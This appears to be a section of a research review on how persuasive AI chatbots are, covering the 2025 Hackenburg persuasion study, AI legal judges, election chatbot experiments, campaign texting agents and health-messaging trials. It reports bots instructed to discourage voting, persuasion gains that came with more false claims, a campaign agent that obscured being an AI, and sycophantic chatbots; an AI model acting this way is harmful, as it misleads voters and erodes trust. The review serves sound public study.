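A model can also get better at debating without being changed itself. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, started with 35 written debating strategies and had copies of one model use them against each other. After each generation of strategies competed, they discarded the worst half and had a model write variations on the rest. In the run they describe in most detail, which used a small 7-billion-parameter model, average ratings rose by roughly 100 to 150 points in the first five generations.

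If ratings are comparable across generations, a strategy that gained this much would beat an average starting strategy 64% to 70% of the time, which is similar to o3's record against Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The outcome of a contest between two models therefore also depends on how well people wrote their instructions. But some of the early gain came from throwing out bad strategies, so it doesn't show that a good prompt would let a small model beat o3.

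### What makes a model persuasive to people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes one AI more persuasive than another. It tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues, and appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December. This is the study that reassured Stafford. Each person talked with one AI, so the comparison is between separate conversations, as it was with the canvassers.

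Comparing commercial models can't isolate the effect of size, because companies also train their models in different and mostly secret ways. The researchers therefore used open models, which anyone can download and modify, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They gave them all the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that differences in persuasiveness would mostly reflect size. They measured size by the amount of computation used to train each model before this further training.

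They tested two kinds of post-training, which is further training of a finished model towards a goal. The first trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The second trained a separate scoring model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. The persuader then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

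Software also randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation, including a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. To personalise their arguments, some models used the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and others also used details such as age and political party.

| What changed | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation, with the same further training | 1.8 |
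| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant |
| Sending the highest-scoring of 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

The last row compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. At that rate, a gain of 3.5 points from size alone would take more than 150 times as much computation (10^(3.5 / 1.6)).

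Among the models that companies had trained themselves, size predicted little about persuasiveness. Ten times the computation was associated with an estimated gain of 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9). GPT-4.5 probably used about five times as much computation as GPT-4o, and Grok 3 about twelve times as much. GPT-4.5 had an effect of 10.5 points and Grok 3 had 9.1, compared with 11.8 for the March version of GPT-4o and 8.6 for the August version. A model that is stronger in the usual sense is therefore not always more persuasive.

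Personalisation had the smallest reliable effect, although people often fear it most. But the models received only a few facts about a stranger, so the study provides little evidence about an assistant with access to a year of someone's private conversations.

### How a small model caught up

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, had a persuasive effect of about 6 points on its own and about 9 when the scoring model chose its replies. The higher figure matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but was below the March 2025 version.

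The method works because a model's replies vary in quality. Suppose their persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the scores have a correlation of r with how persuasive the replies really are. The highest-scoring of 12 replies is then better than a typical one by about

1.63 × r × s.

The multiplier rises only to 1.87 with 20 replies, so writing more soon stops helping much. The gain depends mostly on how accurate the scores are and how much the replies differ. This probably explains why the same method added only 0.6 points on average to the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from. They also think 2.3 points understates what the method could do for open models, since the scoring model chose only among replies written to the same instruction.

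The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but this system was not really small, because its scoring model was a version of GPT-4o. The researchers trained it through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much each listener's opinion changed. Someone working without OpenAI would need another scoring model and a similar collection of conversations.

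Transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects may be harder to get than the model. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts from their 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, partly because labelled transcripts could be used to train persuasion models.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The changes that made models more persuasive in the 2025 study mostly made them less accurate. An automated check, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across all the models accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's. Choosing replies by score lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

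Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, post-training and personalisation.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation in the average condition and 6.6 in the most persuasive one. The most persuasive condition had about 1.7 times the effect of the average one, but about seven times as many inaccurate claims.

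A more persuasive model doesn't have to be less accurate, though. Among the open models with the same further training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate but did not clearly change how persuasive they were. Telling the largest Llama model to invent information made its claims less accurate but did not significantly change how persuasive it was.

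False claims therefore look more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause. If so, developers could make a persuasive model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. But they would face little pressure to do so from persuaders or listeners, because a persuader loses nothing when a false claim works as well as a true one, and listeners don't seem to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

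### The models of 2026

Six models argued against the human experts in 2026, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best of them. Across the first two experiments, the AI models without limits on length or speed had an average effect of 13.9 points. The best individual human, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points.

Human persuaders within the same group differed surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points after allowing for chance. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 study was five times as large, so choosing a model probably matters more than choosing between two equally qualified people, at least in a text conversation with a stranger.

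There may not be one strongest persuader, however. When newer models argued about conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro did but lowered it less. A single rating worked well for the four models in the debate tournament, but it would hide a difference like this.

### A judge who can tell which argument is better

A better argument only helps if the listener can recognise it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this with AI judges in legal disputes. They used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges disagreed, so good lawyers could plausibly have argued either side.

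GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, decided the cases after reading an argument for each side. All the advocates except GPT-4o also served as judges. Models were assigned to parties at random, so every advocate would win half the time if arguments made no difference. Averaged over all match-ups, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In each judge's most unequal match-up, which for most judges was GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the figure ranged from 63% to over 90%.

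Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the arguments, and separately gave each judge only an argument against its own first view.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal match-up | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Judge changes its mind after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
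| DeepSeek 3.1 without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Gemini 3 Pro kept its position when it was given only the opposing side, while GPT-5-nano switched 82% of the time, although both models look hard to persuade on the first measure alone. When GPT-5-nano was given two arguments, reversing their order changed its verdict about as often as if it had chosen at random. The stronger advocate had little advantage there because GPT-5-nano could not distinguish the better argument from the worse one.

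DeepSeek could identify the better advocate and usually sided with it. The most capable judges could presumably identify it too, but a good argument often failed to change their own positions. A stronger model's advantage therefore seems smallest with a very weak judge, largest with a judge of middling ability, and moderate with a strong one. This pattern is based on only 15 cases, and "stronger" here just means the model that won more often.

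Some of the changes in answers after reversing the order of the arguments are noise. With no arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could differ in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 15%, of cases. Reversing the order changed its answer in 11% of cases, which noise alone could explain. GPT-5-nano changed its answer more often than the 40% maximum that the same calculation gives, so the order made a real difference.

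Some advocates do better than others partly because of which arguments they make, not only how well they present them. Suttle and Lillis had two copies of GPT-4o argue against each other and gave one a summary of the arguments from the real case. They did the same with GPT-5.1. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons. The benefit was small, but it seemed larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, which presumably had fewer good arguments of its own.

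### Who gains influence

In the latest version of their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Influence could go to whoever can use the best models, often the large companies, campaigns and states that already have the most resources. Or, if both sides can use the best models, influence could go to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for.

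Both forecasts depend on how much a persuader loses by using the next-best model. Suppose one campaign uses the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, with an effect of 11.8 points, while its rival has only the August 2024 version, with 8.6. If the campaigns talk to different people, the rival can make up the difference by reaching 36% more people (11.76 / 8.62 ≈ 1.36). Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people it reaches than in how persuasive it is, so an advantage in reach could easily outweigh the better model's advantage in persuasiveness.

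A wealthy campaign might still win, but mainly because it can pay for more conversations. The best instruction in the 2025 study raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training computation did, and anyone can write an instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap access could help small charities and local groups compete with richer rivals. The evidence for the first forecast is therefore fairly weak as long as companies sell their best models to everyone.

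The advantage could be much larger if people heard both sides together. A judge who is undecided between two positions may need only a slightly better argument to choose one, which is how DeepSeek came to side with the stronger advocate 90% of the time. It is unclear whether people would do the same, because the debate tournament and the legal cases used AI judges, and the listeners in the 2025 study heard only one AI. If they would, a person helped by a weaker model might lose an argument, much as the user of a weaker bargaining agent might lose money.

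The evidence that companies can decide what their models will argue for is more direct. In the conspiracy experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, but three rival models complied, so a persuader could have used one of those instead. When one company's model refuses to argue for a side, that side loses only the difference in persuasive effect between that model and the best one still available. The loss would be about 3 points if the March version of GPT-4o refused and the alternative were the small Llama model with its scoring system. If every capable model refused, the side would lose the whole effect of nearly 12 points.

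If a model agreed to argue for both parties but did it better for one, that would be much harder to notice than a refusal. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows that post-training can change a model's persuasive effect by several points for all its users at once, although nothing in the study suggests that the change favoured a political side. Outsiders could check for such a bias by having the same model argue both sides of many issues to randomly assigned listeners.

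On this evidence, the second forecast seems better founded than the first. Good open models limit how far it holds, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. However, the small Llama model caught up only by using tens of thousands of conversations in which someone had measured the effect on the listener. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people a day could probably collect such data far more easily than a campaign could.

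## Chatbots that talk to voters in elections

Most experiments on political persuasion asked about policies, on which many people have no firm opinion. Presidential elections are a harder test because most voters already know whom they support. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. It also covers a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

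In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. They also chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them from a list of 19, and wrote about why. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or for Trump, and gave their ratings again afterwards.

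The bot received the person's ratings and written answers, along with instructions to be respectful and fact-based. One model decided whether a reply needed a web search, a second ran the search, and a third wrote the reply. The Canadian and Polish experiments used much the same design with versions of GPT and DeepSeek, plus Llama in Canada.

### How far preferences moved

The three election experiments had no group that discussed a neutral topic, so their main result is the gap between people who talked to bots arguing for opposing sides. If both bots worked equally well, each moved people by half that gap.

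| Experiment | People | Gap between opposing bots, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, people without a strong view | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

In the United States, the gap was about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and about 2.0 points in conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. Each bot had more effect on the opposing candidate's supporters than on its own candidate's. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron and 2.3 according to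 CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

Waldron also reports that the Canadian and Polish bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, but the average shift among everyone who talked to one bot was about half that. Compared with their first ratings, Canadians moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney or 5.2 towards Pierre Poilievre, and each Polish bot moved people by about 5. Opponents of a candidate may well have moved further than this average, since supporters had little room to move. But people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nobody argues with them, and without a neutral group we can't subtract this change. A campaign with one bot should probably expect to move the people it talks to by about 5 points on average in an election like these.

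The most likely reason for the smaller American effect is that people had already made up their minds. Most of them probably knew a lot about Donald Trump before talking to a chatbot. First ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in second ratings in the United States, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland.

The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, since few voters had spent years thinking about psychedelics. This experiment did have a neutral group, in which a bot argued that cats are better than dogs. Among people strongly opposed to legalisation, the bot arguing for it raised support by 14.8 points more than the conversation about cats did. That comparison included only 99 people, and the interval runs from 6 to 24 points. The shift seemed specific to psychedelics, because attitudes to cannabis did not clearly change.

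### From a preference to a vote

In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee asked how many people had switched sides. Lin and colleagues' results on vote choice come closer to answering this. The researchers asked people whom they would vote for if the election were that day, with not voting as an option.

| Bot arguing for | Rise in the share who would vote for that candidate | Lead over the group that talked to the opposing bot |
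|---|---|---|
| Harris | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Trump | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Carney | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Poilievre | 7.2 | 9.8 |

These figures are percentage points, so they measure shares of people. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). That share is close to the gap between the groups that talked to opposing bots. In Canada, the net gain for the candidate the bot supported was smaller, at 5 to 7 percentage points.

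As instructed, the American bots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting, for instance by arguing that one vote makes no difference or that abstaining is a form of protest. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* describes this as voter suppression.

Encouragement slightly raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale after talking to the pro-Trump bot and by 2.4 after talking to the pro-Harris one. Discouragement had no measurable effect, even though most people started at 100 and had plenty of room to fall. Any conversation about an election could make people keener to vote, which may have hidden a small discouraging effect.

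### More than a month later

Lin and colleagues contacted the Americans again more than a month after the conversations, and 84% responded. They estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who didn't respond had gone back to their original view.

These estimates come from a regression that predicts each person's change at the follow-up from their change immediately after the conversation. The coefficient was 0.34, where 1 would mean the whole change lasted and 0 would mean none of it did. This method detects a lasting effect more easily than comparing the two groups again, because it uses each person's own immediate change.

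However, it gives up some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who were already wavering might move further during the conversation and also drift further over the next month, whatever the bot had told them. The simple comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is safer. It found a gap of about 0.75 points, 26% of the original, which was not statistically significant. The share who would vote for Harris still differed by 3.0 percentage points between the groups, while the share for Trump did not differ.

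A third is a plausible estimate, but the evidence doesn't rule out a much smaller one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 15% remained when they tested policy attitudes after five to ten months, and one would expect more to remain after a shorter delay.

### Taking away the facts

In Canada and Poland, some bots had instructions to avoid specific facts about the candidates and use analogies and metaphors instead. The gap between opposing bots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the bot for Karol Nawrocki, the right-wing candidate in Poland, moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

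As in the conspiracy experiments, the instruction removed more than facts. The bots also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer likely objections. The gap was 1.6 points smaller for another group of Polish bots that did not personalise their arguments, but the interval runs from a decrease of 6 points to an increase of 3, which leaves the effect of personalisation uncertain.

### Less accurate on the right

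The bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries, but the gap was much larger in the United States. On a 0-to-100 accuracy scale, the pro-Trump bot scored 22.5 points below the pro-Harris bot. With ordinary instructions, the right-leaning bots scored only about 2 points lower in Canada and 6 in Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the claims for right-leaning candidates as substantially more inaccurate across countries, but that is really only true of the American experiment.

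The American difference also appeared in other models. Lin and colleagues had 12 of them write opening replies to 400 of the participants, and every model's pro-Trump replies were less accurate. Gordon Pennycook, the other senior researcher, notes in Waldron that social media users on the right also share more inaccurate information than users on the left. Models that learn from what people write online could pick up the same imbalance, which is roughly what Vargiu and Nai suggest.

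An AI model also did the fact-checking, so bias in the checker could instead explain the finding. Lin and colleagues tested the checker on 207 news articles. Its ratings correlated more strongly with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers (0.79) than the professionals' ratings did with one another (0.62). They also showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, whose average opinion agreed with the checker on every verdict.

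Neither test fully settles the matter, because the checker seems to have penalized bias and omissions as well as falsehoods. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's integrity and to another praising Harris's transparency, in both cases partly for heavy bias. A passage crediting Trump's tax reforms with economic growth scored 25, largely because it left out that the growth had begun under Barack Obama. One of the study's referees had asked about this kind of claim, since it is unclear whether praise for a president's record can be checked as fact. Some of the 22.5 points may therefore reflect one-sided opinion. Checking whether a news story happened is a different task, so the news articles don't resolve this. The Democrats and Republicans read the checker's reasoning before they judged it, which may have influenced them.

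The same referee found the results mildly reassuring, because the bots were polite and fairly accurate compared with cable news or an ill-informed relative.

### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns are now using this technology ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. CBS News describes AI agents that text voters, answer their questions and sometimes try to persuade them. One firm, the Democratic consultancy Vector Political, reported sending over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is a response rate of

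35,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 1.2%.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had a similar result. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with the agent, a rate of 1.7%. These rates are per text, so the share of people who replied would be higher if some voters received several. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour.

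The campaign agents could be less persuasive than the bots in the experiments. Convos.ai, a company that supplies them, lets its agent discuss only material from the campaign, such as speeches and press releases. This should prevent some invented claims, though the agent could still mislead voters with true statements. If a campaign has little information on its website, its agent will also have few facts to offer, and the Canadian and Polish bots lost most of their effect without facts.

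Vector trained its agent in deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic listening. Deep canvassing has worked for human canvassers, but researchers who ran experiments with chatbots mostly credit evidence rather than empathy for persuading people. Listening may still help by keeping voters in a text conversation they can leave at any moment. Participants in the experiments were paid, so they had a reason to stay.

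### From texts to votes

The expected effect of a texting campaign is a product:

extra votes = texts × response rate × effect on vote choice × share of the effect left on election day.

The table applies this to Vector's total, using results from the American experiment.

| Step | Assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Vector's reported total | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | 1.2% of texts lead to one | 35,000 |
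| Votes gained at first | The candidate gains 2 percentage points among people who talk | 700 |
| Votes left on election day | A third of the effect lasts a month | About 230 |

The calculation also assumes that people who reply to a campaign's text respond to its arguments the way paid participants did after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes, and that everyone votes as they said they would. It assumes that the text has no effect on the 98.8% who don't reply, and that the other side does nothing in response. The effect of 2 percentage points already includes supporters who become more willing to vote, because the question offered not voting as an option.

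The 230 votes would be spread over every race the firm works on. Under the same assumptions, a campaign that texted 300,000 voters once each in a single district would have 3,500 conversations and gain about 23 votes. Even if all 23 voters switched from the opponent, the margin would change by 46 votes, which would rarely decide a race for Congress.

Under more generous assumptions, Vector's texts would yield about 2,450 votes. This estimate uses the 7-percentage-point effect of the Poilievre bot in Canada and assumes that all the conversations took place just before the vote, so the effect had no time to fade. Effects that large might be plausible for a little-known candidate or ballot measure. The number could equally be close to zero if the people who reply are mostly committed supporters or angry opponents.

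By the cautious estimate, it takes about 12,900 texts to gain one extra vote, so each cent in the price of a text adds $129 to the cost of that vote. By the generous estimate, it takes about 1,200 texts, so each cent adds $12. At a hypothetical price of 3 cents per text, excluding the vendor's fees, an extra vote would cost about $390 by the cautious estimate and $37 by the generous one.

The overall effect is small mainly because few people responded. A 2-point effect on 1.2% of people averages 0.023 percentage points across everyone the firm texted. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but an advertisement can work without a reply. In Waldron, Rand also calls getting people to engage with the bots a high bar to clear.

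Jessica Alter of the group Tech for Campaigns argues that chatbots reach people who would never talk to a canvasser at the door. If she is right, chatbots add to a campaign's other persuasion instead of replacing it. They also collect information. Convos.ai scores each voter from 0 to 100 on support for the candidate, and Parsi's campaign received every conversation. Parsi then called many of the people who disagreed with him most. Knowing whom to call may well help a campaign more than the votes a chatbot wins by itself.

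### Why there is so little field evidence

The firms' figures count messages and conversations, but none shows whether anyone voted differently. Good evidence on this seems to be missing.

The laboratory effects may not carry over to real campaigns. As in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the participants had agreed to talk, and one referee argued that such people may be unusually open to new arguments. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, but didn't record whether they voted or donated.

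Participants may also have trusted the bots more than they would trust a campaign's, since a text from a candidate's team is obviously biased. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues report telling the Americans that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental and that the purpose was to see how people and AI interact, and explaining the real purpose only afterwards.

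Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory made little difference. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus views with people who held misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. The second study is closer to the situation of a campaign's agent.

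The other reading is that nobody has measured the effect well, and simple statistics make this quite believable. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups in an evenly split election, a study needs roughly

people per group = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / effect².

If a campaign texted one random group of voters and not another, the expected difference between the groups would be 0.023 percentage points. Detecting that difference would require about 73 million people per group, so a trial of any realistic size would miss it, even if every conversation worked as well as in the laboratory.

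A better design would wait until a voter replies, then randomly assign them to an agent that argues for the candidate or one that only answers practical questions about voting. The expected difference would then be the full 2 percentage points, which takes 10,000 people per group to detect. If the agent also asked people at the start how they planned to vote, about 1,000 per group might be enough, because first answers explained about 90% of the variation in later ones in the American experiment. Vector has had 35,000 conversations, so a large firm could run such a trial if enough voters answered a second question afterwards. Testing whether a third of the effect lasts would take at least nine times as many people.

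The second reading seems to better explain why the evidence is missing, but that doesn't mean the experimental effects hold outside the laboratory. Which reading is right may hardly matter for the coming election, because at current response rates the total effect on votes is small even if the experiments are exactly right.

### What voters are told

Most American states do not require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI, according to CBS News. Parsi's campaign tells them at the start. In a demonstration that Convos.ai built around Trump's 2024 campaign, the first message came from "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which many people would take to be a person. The agent described itself as a digital assistant only when the reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker.

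Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI would probably do little to reduce persuasion, because everyone in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI and the bots still persuaded them. The better argument for disclosure is that voters ought to know who can read their conversations. Santalucia described a woman who told Vector's agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. She knew it was a digital assistant, but it is less clear whether she knew that people could read the conversation, as Santalucia was doing at the time. Telling people only that they are talking to an AI might even make them less guarded.

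Vargiu and Nai expect regulation will need to go further, by limiting political outreach and requiring developers to be open about what they trained a model to do.

### Advice that voters ask for

Far more people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT than answer a campaign's text. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*. That is about a fifth of adults, although presumably only some of them ask about elections.

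NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He gave it his principles, and it compared the candidates against them after a disclaimer that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. A retired council employee in Wisconsin had Gemini make a table comparing two candidates for governor. Other voters used chatbots for local races that newspapers barely cover.

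Johnson chose the questions, and nobody had instructed the model to win him over to a particular candidate, so the main risks differ from those of a campaign's agent. A campaign's agent pushes every voter towards the same candidate, while a general chatbot may agree too readily with whatever each voter already thinks. Johnson calls ChatGPT a people pleaser. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins University, warns that people may come away more confident without having learned much. If chatbots only reinforced voters' existing leanings, the effects on the two sides would partly cancel out in the election result, but voters would be no better informed.

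A consistent political bias would not cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of voters asked a chatbot about a race and its answers moved 0.5% of them to one side. The overall shift would be 0.025 percentage points, slightly more than the initial effect of the campaign texts in the earlier calculation. A bias that small would be very hard to notice, and it could affect every race that people asked the model about. OpenAI told NPR that it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral. But companies don't disclose how they train their models or choose sources, as Batista points out, so outsiders can't easily check.

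Chatbots that talk to voters probably matter most in local races. The bots in Lin and colleagues' experiments moved people by a few points on Harris and Trump, and by much more on a ballot measure that few had thought about. Voters also seem to turn to chatbots for contests like this, where they know little and have few other sources. A model has the least reliable information to draw on in these races, so its mistakes are likely to be more common and harder to catch.

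Some voters take precautions. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, checks one chatbot's answers against another's. Batista considers this better than asking the same model twice, though he has seen no evidence that it works. He also suggests that voters hide their preferences when they ask questions. Lakshmi Iyer, a volunteer in Pennsylvania, built a ballot website with Claude and told it to use only candidates' own speeches and official sites.

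Developers of voting tools have tried similar restrictions. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a toolkit that uses written instructions to limit what a general model does. Older voting-advice websites needed people to prepare all the information in advance. A model that searches the web can cover almost any race, but it may state something false with complete confidence. The experiments on conspiracy theories found that the same models can be fairly careful or quite misleading depending on their instructions, so such restrictions could plausibly help. But they protect only the voters who use these tools, and most people will presumably use the chatbot they already have.

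## Chatbots that argue about vaccines and treatment

Doctors largely agree on many health questions, whereas an election has no correct answer. For example, they agree that children should be vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer, but many parents still hesitate. A chatbot that argues for the vaccine is arguing for the correct answer, and it is usually compared with an existing health agency leaflet.

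Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot conversations with public health materials in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, which *JAMA Network Open* published in 2026 as *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. The trial recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, hadn't had it. The parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 27.

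About a week later, each parent was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group received no message. Another read about 600 words from their own country's health agency, on a page that stayed open for at least three minutes. The other two talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructed to encourage vaccination. In one of these groups GPT-4o wrote in its usual style, and in the other it kept to three sentences per message.

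| Gain over no message, in points | Straight away | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3, not significant | 3.7, not significant |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0, not significant |

At first, the usual-style chatbot and the official text did not differ clearly, while the short-reply chatbot did clearly worse than the text. It is less certain that the text's effect lasted longer. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that it did, because only the text still had a significant effect at 45 days. But the usual-style chatbot's effect of 3.7 points only just missed significance (p = .053), and the text's 2.2-point lead over it has an interval from 1.8 points in the chatbot's favour to 6.1 in the text's. The text kept 44% of its initial effect and the usual-style chatbot 31%, which is close to the third that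 seemed to remain a month after the American election conversations.

About 13% of parents who started the session with the usual-style chatbot never gave a final rating, compared with 3% of those assigned the text. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically, which works well only if the parents who dropped out resembled those who stayed.

A larger American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, reached a similar result with 7,368 people, some of whom did not yet have children. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, compared with 8.0 and 5.5 for a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Neither difference between the chatbot and the brochure was significant, though an advantage of 4 or 5 points for the chatbot is possible. The chatbot produced gains of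 over 30 points more often than the brochure did, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data.

### Why a leaflet can keep up

In the conspiracy experiments, an AI that argued with people did much better than a static list of facts, so the leaflet's success is surprising. One possible explanation is that the official text was good.

*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a trial of 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. Reading an expert-written page for patients made people 7.5 points more willing to take a stool test than reading a short story did. Also compared with the short story, a single GPT-4.1 message tailored to details such as age and gender raised willingness by 12.9 points, and a GPT-4.1 chatbot raised it by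 13.8.

The AI's single message beat the expert page without any conversation, so the page's main weakness was not that its text was fixed. The page was written at about an American eleventh-grade level and was harder to read than the AI's message. The official HPV texts were easier, especially the British one, and a chatbot might well have beaten a worse leaflet. However, the bowel-cancer trial could not establish that the chatbot and the single message were equally effective. On the stool test, the chatbot could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 points worse to 5 points better than the single message. Neither AI format beat the expert page at making people more willing to have a colonoscopy.

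The amount of information may matter too. The usual-style HPV chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation, and the official texts had 589 to 680. The short-reply chatbot wrote about 370 words and had the smallest effect. This fits the evidence from the debaters that persuasion depends on how much information a persuader conveys, although the two chatbots also differed in tone.

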